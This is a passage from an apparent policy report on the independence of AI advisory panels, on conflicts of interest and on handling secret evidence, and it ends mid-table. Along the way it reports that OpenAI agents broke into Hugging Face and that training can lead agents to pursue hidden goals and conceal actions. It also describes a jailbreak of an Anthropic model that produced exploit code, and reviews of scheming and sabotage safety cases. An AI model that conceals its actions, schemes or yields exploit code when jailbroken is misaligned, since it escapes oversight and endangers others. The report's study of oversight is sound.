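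A declaration of interests should cover jobs, shares, grants, free computing time and close family, and any job the member is negotiating. International bodies differ on who can read these declarations. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts individual forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), members declare their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them.

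Candidates may disclose their financial interests more fully if the review is confidential, and some good candidates will not want their finances made public. But confidential review requires outsiders to trust the reviewers. Publishing the name of each company in which a member has an interest, with a broad range for the amount, would protect most of the member's privacy while letting a rival or a journalist spot omissions.

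Recusal means that a member stands aside from a matter in which they have a conflict of interest. If the rule covers only the vote, a respected member can still settle the matter during the discussion. Under a better rule, the member answers questions, leaves the room and receives no further papers on the subject. The chair should decide who stands aside, someone else should decide whether the chair does, and the minutes should record both decisions. If half the panel has to leave whenever a large developer is discussed, the sponsor has appointed too many people with conflicts.

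### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel publishes one report a year, plus briefs on topics it considers necessary, and its reports may not prescribe policy. The UN chose its 40 members in five steps:

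1. It held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.
2. Candidates disclosed their conflicts of interest as part of the nomination.
3. The UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, as Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer.
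4. Guterres recommended 40 names. He had to weigh expertise, discipline, geography, gender and the wishes of member states. He could not choose UN employees, or more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.
5. The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

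The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the US government also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it. The published call and criteria address part of that complaint, but outsiders still can't check why one applicant got a seat and another did not. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee, a manager at a state-owned bank, had a conflict of interest.

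Most members are academics, but one in eight works for a large company that builds AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

All 40 terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, so the whole panel could change at once. The resolution sets no grounds or procedure for dismissing a member. But it allows the General Assembly to decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference should continue, so states may be considering the panel's future while its members are still writing.

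The resolution also gave the panel no budget of its own. The General Assembly asked Guterres to find staff within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which must be public. According to a United Nations transcript, when a journalist asked how an organisation short of cash would pay for the panel, Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to find funding. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from eBay's founder.

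### Testing the criticisms

Critics questioned the panel's independence within days of its first report, in July 2026. The most detailed criticism came from Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

Three claims are worth separating. Missing disclosure means outsiders cannot check a tie. A conflict of interest means a tie exists. Influence means the tie changed what the panel did, and influence takes the most evidence to establish.

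| Criticism | Made by | What it establishes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report names donors but gives no amounts or conditions | Tucker and colleagues | Missing disclosure | The sums and the agreements |
| Members' declarations of interest are not public | Tucker and colleagues | Missing disclosure | The declarations, which the UN already holds |
| The secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy aims | Tucker and colleagues | A route for influence, but no use of it | Drafts from before and after staff comments |
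| One member is a manager at a state-owned bank | Ukraine | A conflict of interest | A record of recusals |
| The priorities match the research of prominent members | Tucker and colleagues | Possible influence | A record of how the panel chose its topics |

Tucker and colleagues say the gaps in disclosure are "not evidence of capture". They also ask whether governments can alter the panel's findings, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The United Nations says that the findings are not subject to its review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The UN is the panel's sponsor, but its claim is specific, and any of the 40 members could contradict it.

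Member states were unwilling to let the UN's digital office run the panel's secretariat and wanted to draw on staff from across the UN system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies. States also failed to agree on how the panel would set its rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to agree on their own working methods and publish them.

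The complaint about priorities is the only one in the table that compares members' interests with what they wrote. Tucker and colleagues found that the report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. Experts who study catastrophic risk may have steered the report towards it, but they may also study it because they think it matters most, which would produce the same emphasis.

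The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), allows a rough test of whether the panel is lenient toward developers. The brief covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It says the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. A panel that favored developers would probably not have published that concern.

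Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a company's negligence as a fault of the model, which draws attention away from legal liability and makes the product seem more powerful. They have a point about the brief's emphasis, although it does discuss liability. But the dispute is about how to explain the incident, and people with no ties to industry take both sides.

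Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, said at the brief's launch that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for developers, also called for calmer language there. Without their comments, Barral's remark could more easily be read as a developer playing down the danger.

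Ahmed (2026) made the most serious allegation four days later, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Such a tie is less direct than a job at the company or shares in it. It matters most if the donor still stands to profit from the company, or if the panel member's organisation could not operate without the donor's money.

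The UN's procedure allows for candidates with conflicts of interest, so its acknowledgement of them is less dramatic than it sounds. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. The UN could answer most of its critics by publishing each conflict alongside the measure agreed for it. Readers could then see, for instance, whether the member from Microsoft, which is a major shareholder in OpenAI, was recused from the brief on OpenAI.

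None of these criticisms demonstrates influence, but this is only mildly reassuring because the UN has not published the documents that could demonstrate it.

### One expert in several posts

Bengio also belongs to the EU's scientific panel, chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and has chaired the International AI Safety Report. His last documented term as the report's chair ended in March 2026. Kahl, who stresses that he is not accusing Bengio of anything, asks whether any institution checks how such roles interact.

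His best example is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. The project later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, for research he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, which is an important safeguard, but it did not answer the part of the question about declarations and recusal. It is also unclear whether the board helped set the fund's priorities, which could favour an applicant long before grants are awarded.

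The government separately awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to employ staff for the International AI Safety Report. It chose Mila because the writers had to answer to Bengio as the report's chair. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, but a minister told the Lords that the law required them only to confirm that they had done so. Each decision may have been sound under its own rules, but Kahl argues that following those rules doesn't show that anyone considered the roles together.

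Overlapping membership also makes agreement between panels less informative. If three panels with shared members reach the same conclusion, a minister may still cite them as three independent opinions. Bengio has had a role in all three international bodies described here. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists Balaraman Ravindran, who is also a member of the UN panel, as India's representative.

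A ban on holding several posts would be too strict for a field with few senior experts, and a member who knows another panel's work can prevent duplication. Kahl suggests that each institution consider an expert's other roles when they are relevant to the post it is offering. Panels could also add a sentence naming the members they share whenever they cite each other.

### The EU's High-Level Expert Group

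The European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked them to write ethics guidelines. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Its members included employees of Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Zalando, alongside academics and campaigners for consumers and digital rights.

One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the drafting process in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He counted only four ethicists in the group. He and a colleague from Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed red lines on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and members who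 wanted a positive vision insisted on deleting "red lines" throughout. The final guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the process ethics washing, though he thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

The group's December 2018 draft supports a less sinister reading. In it, the group told the public that members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and asked for comments. In June 2019 the group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring, so the industry members did not keep the idea out of European policy for long.

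The two accounts are compatible because a determined minority can remove strong wording in a group that works by consensus. Industry therefore did not need a majority to get its way. A vote and a right to record dissent would have helped Metzinger more than better balance among the members.

### The President's Council in the United States

The White House says President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In March 2026 Trump named thirteen members to the council. Most are technology executives and investors, and none is known mainly for AI safety research. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. David Sacks, Trump's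 former AI adviser, also serves on the council.

These members know a lot about building and financing AI, and several would lose money if the government restricted it. A warning from them would therefore be persuasive, but someone independent would need to check any reassurance they gave. The Associated Press account from 8 November 2026 gives no sign that the report has been published.

### Terms and dismissal

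A fixed term lets members criticise the sponsor without worrying each month about their position. If the term is renewable, that worry returns as the term nears its end, so a single term of four or five years is safer, though the panel loses experienced members sooner. Staggered terms, with perhaps a third of the seats falling vacant every other year, prevent a new minister from replacing everyone at once. Neither arrangement protects members if the sponsor can dismiss them at will.

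The mandate should list the grounds for dismissal, such as a serious undeclared conflict of interest, a breach of confidentiality or long absence. It should rule out dismissal over the content of advice and omit "loss of confidence", which could be used to justify any dismissal. An outsider, perhaps the president of a national academy, should confirm that the ground applies. A minister could fairly object that she has to be able to trust the chair, who sees private papers and speaks for the panel. One compromise would let her replace the chair if she publishes her reasons, with the former chair staying on as an ordinary member.

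Such a rule would have changed the case of David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD. He also criticised the government for tightening the law on cannabis against the council's advice. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, removed him the same month, saying that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy.

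Johnson had some reason to worry, since the public may mistake a chair's opinion for the panel's. But Nutt had given the lecture as an academic and was largely defending advice that the council had already published. A rule allowing members to discuss published advice if they make clear whom they speak for would have dealt with the confusion without a dismissal.

Five more members resigned within two weeks of the dismissal. The law at the time required the council to include people from particular professions, so the resignations raised doubts about whether it could still function. The dispute led the government to issue the Principles of Scientific Advice in 2010. Parliament removed the list of required professions a year later.

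The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went much further in June 2025, when he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee. His department also said that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause that delay, but the department treated it as a reason for dismissal.

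The evidence for the conflicts was mostly old. Kennedy had claimed that 97% of members had conflicts, but that figure came from a 2009 inspector general's report on all of the disease control agency's advisory committees, and it was the share of disclosure forms with at least one omission. The same report did find that 64% of the advisers had potential conflicts that officials had failed to identify or resolve. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in a 2025 *JAMA* paper that the share of vaccine committee members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Even a real conflict would have justified removing or recusing only the member who had it, not all 17.

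Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing him over vaccine policy. They added a challenge to the new membership under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be fairly balanced. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had probably broken the law. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes.

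The ruling was preliminary and did not reinstate the dismissed members. It came nine months after the dismissals, and by then the new committee had voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. Still, the balance requirement was a rule that outsiders could enforce in court. No comparable law covers a panel that an AI developer appoints for itself, so its members would have to rely on whatever protection they negotiated in their contracts.

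## Handling evidence that cannot be published

Even well-chosen members can judge only the evidence that reaches them. Some of that evidence will be secret, which can put a panel in three different situations:

- The panel sees evidence that the public cannot. Outsiders have to take the panel's word for it, so the panel should tell them as much as it safely can about what it read and how it checked it.
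- The sponsor relies on evidence that the panel has not seen. The sponsor can then dismiss any advice by saying that the panel would think differently if it knew more, and nobody can test that claim.
- The sponsor, or a company, refuses to give the panel evidence it needs. The panel then has to decide whether it can still reach a conclusion.

### Sound and unsound reasons for secrecy

Instructions for defeating a safeguard are the clearest case for secrecy, because publishing them helps attackers immediately. The danger shrinks once the developer fixes the fault, so any decision to withhold them should have a review date. Personal data stays sensitive for much longer, though a panel can usually work from copies with the names removed. Those copies still need care, because a transcript that mentions a rare illness and a small town may identify the person.

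Protecting trade secrets is also a sound reason to withhold evidence, but companies can easily apply it too broadly. A developer may fairly hide how it trained a model, because a rival could copy the method. But a rival cannot copy the rate at which the model gives dangerous answers, so a company that calls this rate a trade secret is probably protecting its reputation. Governments sometimes also need to protect intelligence sources, but outsiders can rarely check whether that need is real.

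Embarrassment is not a sound reason. Nor is the fear that readers will misunderstand a document, which is better dealt with by explaining it.

Even when the evidence itself has to stay secret, the panel or the sponsor can usually publish:

- that the evidence exists, and its date
- its type, such as a test result, an incident log or a witness's account
- who produced it and who paid for it
- the method, in outline
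- its known limits
- who made the redactions and who checked them

A government can describe tests that it does not publish, as a US report did in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, had compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard tests). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* named all seven models and disclosed that some of the benchmarks were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Readers could not repeat the private tests, but they knew who had written them and could choose to rely more on the public ones.

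Occasionally even the existence of the evidence is sensitive, for instance when it concerns an unfixed flaw. The panel can then record the item privately and publish the entry later.

A person whom a passage would embarrass should not make the final decision on removing it. As a simple check, one panel member could compare the full and redacted texts and publish a sentence on whether the redactions change the meaning.

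### Grades of confidentiality

Sponsors often treat confidentiality as a choice between publishing a document and hiding it. A mandate can offer more choice by defining four grades:

| Grade | Who reads the evidence | Suitable for | What the public still learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Criteria, methods, most test results | Everything |
| Panel | All members, under written terms | Results for unreleased systems, commercial plans | A description and the panel's assessment |
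| Named reader | One or two members, often in a supervised room | Working exploits, raw personal data, source code | A description and what the readers checked |
| Closed | The sponsor alone | Intelligence sources and little else | That the panel did not see it |

The sponsor should propose a grade in writing, state the harm it fears from a lower one, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Each passage should have its own grade so that one sensitive paragraph doesn't keep harmless pages secret. If the chair disagrees with the sponsor, someone outside both the panel and the sponsor should decide.

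The weakness of the named-reader grade is that the other members must trust a colleague's account of evidence they cannot read. The panel should therefore choose the readers itself and include a member likely to be sceptical of the sponsor. If the readers need security clearance, the sponsor should start the process when it appoints them, because clearance can take longer than the whole review.

A panel should not base any conclusion on closed evidence. The sponsor may still act on such evidence, but should say publicly that its reasons include evidence the panel did not review. The sponsor would then find it hard to claim the panel's support for a decision that depended on that evidence.

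### The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, based on evidence it did not publish. The two shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for a smaller group of users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the restriction the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

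The restrictions lasted 18 days:

- On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
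- On 16 June Bloomberg published the letter, according to the Harvard Law Review.
- On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted.
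- On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. But officials had given it only verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to work from a report that it believed was the basis for the order. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

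Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. According to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. A Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a risk without offering evidence that these models posed it.

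CNN's Hadas Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, later identified Amazon as the source of the jailbreak report. The government had described the source only as a trusted partner. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so readers would want to know it was involved before judging the report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Amazon's researchers had in one case prompted Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement does not mention this case.

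The government did not have to disclose any of it. American law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, as the legal website Just Security explains, and the department has often done so with semiconductor exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

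The government had in-house experts at CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among the president's advisers. CAISI did review Anthropic's new safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

An outside panel with access to the models and to Amazon's report could have checked most of the technical claims in a few days:

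- whether the technique worked, by repeating Amazon's prompts and counting the successes
- whether it gave an attacker anything new, by setting the same task for GPT-5.5 and other public models
- whether it was narrow, by trying it on other codebases and on other forbidden requests
- whether the repair worked, by rewording the prompts after Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a filter that detects such requests), which reportedly blocks the technique more than 99% of the time

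These checks would have tested Anthropic's claims as much as the government's. The company was losing customers every day the order stood, so its assurance that the jailbreak was harmless needed independent confirmation. A panel could have published its answers without publishing any prompts.

The panel could not have judged the risk from foreign military intelligence without classified material. A member with clearance could at least have confirmed whether an intelligence assessment existed, whether it predated the order, and whether it concerned these models or AI in general. The government would still have decided how much risk would justify the restrictions.

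A government that fears an attack cannot always wait for experts, and in this case the government had a sound reason to keep the technique secret until Anthropic had blocked it. But it could have imposed the controls at once and given a panel a week to review them. The panel would have finished more than a week before the controls ended, and a finding in the government's favour would have been far more persuasive than Lutnick's letter.

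### The American testing framework

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by its deadline of 1 August 2026. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials then told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish the framework, and did not respond when asked why, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

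*The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column in Semafor, argues for secrecy because the tests may show the government how to attack other countries' computers or defend its own. It adds that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the public is missing less than it thinks. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, which would give it a head start on new hacking techniques. Keeping the questions secret also improves the tests, because developers cannot train their models on the answers.

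Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should hide details that would help attackers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he argues that this does not justify hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether an approval or refusal reflects test results or political connections.

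Londoño's distinction seems right. Schools publish the syllabus and keep the exam questions secret, and the government could do the same. The argument about hacking also doesn't explain why officials would not say who had read the framework.

Secrecy can also disadvantage competitors. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't prepare for them and may reasonably decline to volunteer. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

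The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A panel that relies on freedom of information law for its evidence will probably wait a long time.

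### The end of CAISI's public reports

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told it to halt them while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story relies on unnamed sources, but the reports did stop, and members of Congress asked why in August.

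The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the Associated Press, it was still not publishing its research in November, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Pausing publication for a few weeks to put an order into effect is reasonable, but that explanation is less convincing after five months.

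Supporters of the new reporting line argue that a small office with a budget of $10 million could gain influence and money by moving closer to the president. They may be right, given how little influence its tests had in June. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble detecting changes to the findings because they no longer have reports to compare with the government's statements.

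CAISI's report on DeepSeek allows a rough test for selective use. Lutnick welcomed it as proof that "American AI dominates". He was willing to publish detailed security findings when they embarrassed a Chinese company, so a blanket rule against publishing findings about American models would need a reason that does not also apply to DeepSeek. One possible reason is that American developers submit unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the government published the results. In that case, CAISI could publish the results after the models are released.

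Officials also withheld findings before this administration took office. In October 2024, about 40 researchers tested several AI systems at an event run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The institute never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, sources said the institute wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, but a former employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. A publication rule should therefore apply whichever party holds office.

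### When the panel is refused evidence

New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how the city should manage automated decision systems, software that helps officials make decisions such as which school a child attends. Its members included academics, campaigners and city officials. They asked which systems the city used, but the city did not give them a list. The law that created the task force gave it no power to demand one and did not oblige the city to disclose proprietary information.

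City officials reasonably worried that a broad definition could include ordinary spreadsheets, but they could have started with ten systems that everyone agreed were covered. In April 2019 two task force members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, complained to the City Council that the task force could not do its job without real examples. The final report, published in November 2019, consisted mostly of general recommendations. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published a rival report the next month.

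The members discovered the problem only after accepting their appointments, when resigning would have meant losing what influence they had. Their position would have been stronger if the mandate had listed the documents the city had to supply before the first meeting. A panel that has such a list but still doesn't receive the documents should say so publicly within weeks and limit its conclusions to what it has seen.

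The Royal Statistical Society faced a similar choice in 2020, but before its experts had started advising. England's school exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, was building a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The society offered two of its fellows as advisers. Ofqual asked for a confidentiality agreement, which the society refused because it read the terms as barring the fellows from commenting on the model for five years after the results.

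In August the model lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. After protests, the government abandoned it within four days of the results. Two more statisticians might not have prevented this, because much of the trouble came from the government's instruction to keep grades close to those of earlier years. Refusing left the society free to criticise the model when people most wanted an independent opinion, but it also meant that its fellows never examined the model while Ofqual could still change it.

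Ofqual had good reasons to protect pupils' data and to let advisers discuss unfinished work in private. It did not need five years of silence for either. A narrower clause might read:

> A member must not disclose the contents of any document that the Sponsor has listed as confidential until the Sponsor publishes it or its review date passes. A member may at any time say what kind of evidence the Panel asked for and whether the Panel received it. A member may also comment freely on any method, result or decision that the Sponsor has made public.

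As with the rest of the mandate, experts should ask for such a clause before they accept.

### Outside reviews of developers' evidence

In 2026, six outside reviewers with almost no special access examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

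Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind clarified the intent behind its main claim before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review went roughly as follows:

1. Each member read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's opinion influenced the others at the start.
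2. The team established what the safety case covered and which decision it was meant to support.
3. The members worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, to see whether DeepMind had missed anything.
4. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed every reason to doubt it, and then criticised each other's work.
5. The team weighed the evidence, searched the literature for counterexamples and wrote its own arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

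A panel could copy these steps with modest effort, since the whole review took about four months of one person's time. The reviewers also disclosed that they did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis or a description of the system it was assessing, and that they did not know whether such documents existed. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

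Where DeepMind had not defined a term, the reviewers published their own definition. For example, they took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion. This let them continue the review, but DeepMind could reply that they had assessed a claim it never made. A panel with a mandate could require the developer to define its terms first.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had closer access to developers. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw more than the public version contained, and in its published review it described its access and commented on the redactions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the argument. Readers therefore had an outsider's opinion of the passages they could not see.

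METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement for its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. A developer with that power can remove criticism as easily as details of an exploit, so the report deserves less weight than one METR could publish freely. Readers can make that adjustment because METR disclosed the arrangement. A panel that has to accept such terms should disclose them too, but it would do better to give the developer a fixed time to request redactions and leave the final decision to someone other than the developer.

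These arrangements depend on the developer agreeing to them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR receives computing credits from developers it works with, and that organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access to models and training data. An evaluator that publishes a harsh review may worry that the developer will not invite it back.

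OpenAI promised broader access in November 2026, when it announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It says assessors will receive what each evaluation needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will also see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and public reports are due to follow. If OpenAI decides what an evaluation needs, the evaluators should publish a list of the requests it refuses.

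### The House of Commons proposals

British MPs have worried about voluntary access for some time. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to Computer Weekly, there were press reports by 2024 that the institute could not get some of these models. The Commons science committee wanted the government to name developers that did not comply.

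The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' claims. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

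The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers would have to produce a safety assessment for independent scrutiny before deploying a high-risk system. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

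Under this plan, evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with a developer to keep their access. The committee also heard from former employees about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns, and it recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. Such protection would help panels, because a legal right to documents is of little use if nobody outside the company knows which ones to request.

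The plan's main weakness, as the committee recognises, is that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, beyond the direct reach of British law. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a developer might then release it there late or not at all. The proposals also do not create an advisory panel. If Parliament adopts them, it could let the regulator share evidence with outside experts at different levels of confidentiality, so that each panel doesn't have to negotiate its own access.

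### When openness excludes good evidence

Requiring officials to use only public evidence can be as harmful as too much secrecy. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that gave greater weight to certain studies of how harm increases with exposure to a pollutant if outsiders could obtain the underlying data and check the results. The agency said the rule would make its science more transparent. The head of the agency could grant exemptions.

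Many of the best studies of pollution rely on medical records that researchers have promised to keep private. The Harvard Six Cities study followed about 8,000 American adults and found in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Industry groups and some politicians attacked it because the researchers would not release participants' data. Under the 2021 rule, a study like this could have counted for less than a weaker one with public data.

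But the Health Effects Institute, which is funded by both the agency and the motor industry, had already arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the confidential data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. The reanalysis protected participants' privacy and gave the public good reason to trust the result.

The agency's rule lasted less than a month. A federal judge in Montana found that the agency had wrongly treated it as purely procedural, and he struck it down on 1 February 2021 at the new administration's request.

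President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order on "gold standard science". It directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for national security, personal data and confidential business information. These exceptions make the order milder than a ban on unpublished evidence, but many scientists objected that political appointees would decide whether research met the standard. Fifteen months later, the same administration kept its AI testing framework secret. The national security exception may have allowed this, but the episode suggests that an openness rule does little to restrain the officials who interpret its exceptions.

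A rule that panels may use only public evidence would be especially damaging in AI. It would exclude most incident reports, every working exploit, and tests that developers have not seen, which are often the most informative tests. A panel should therefore ask whether anyone independent has checked the evidence, and treat public access as one way to make such checks possible.

### An evidence log

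An evidence log lists everything important that a panel relied on or asked for, and how far the panel trusted each item. The panel can keep the full log private and publish a version without the sensitive details.

Suppose that the imaginary ministry's panel is advising on the benefits chatbot. Its published log might contain these four entries:

| Item | Source | Access | Check made | Weight given |
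|---|---|---|---|---|
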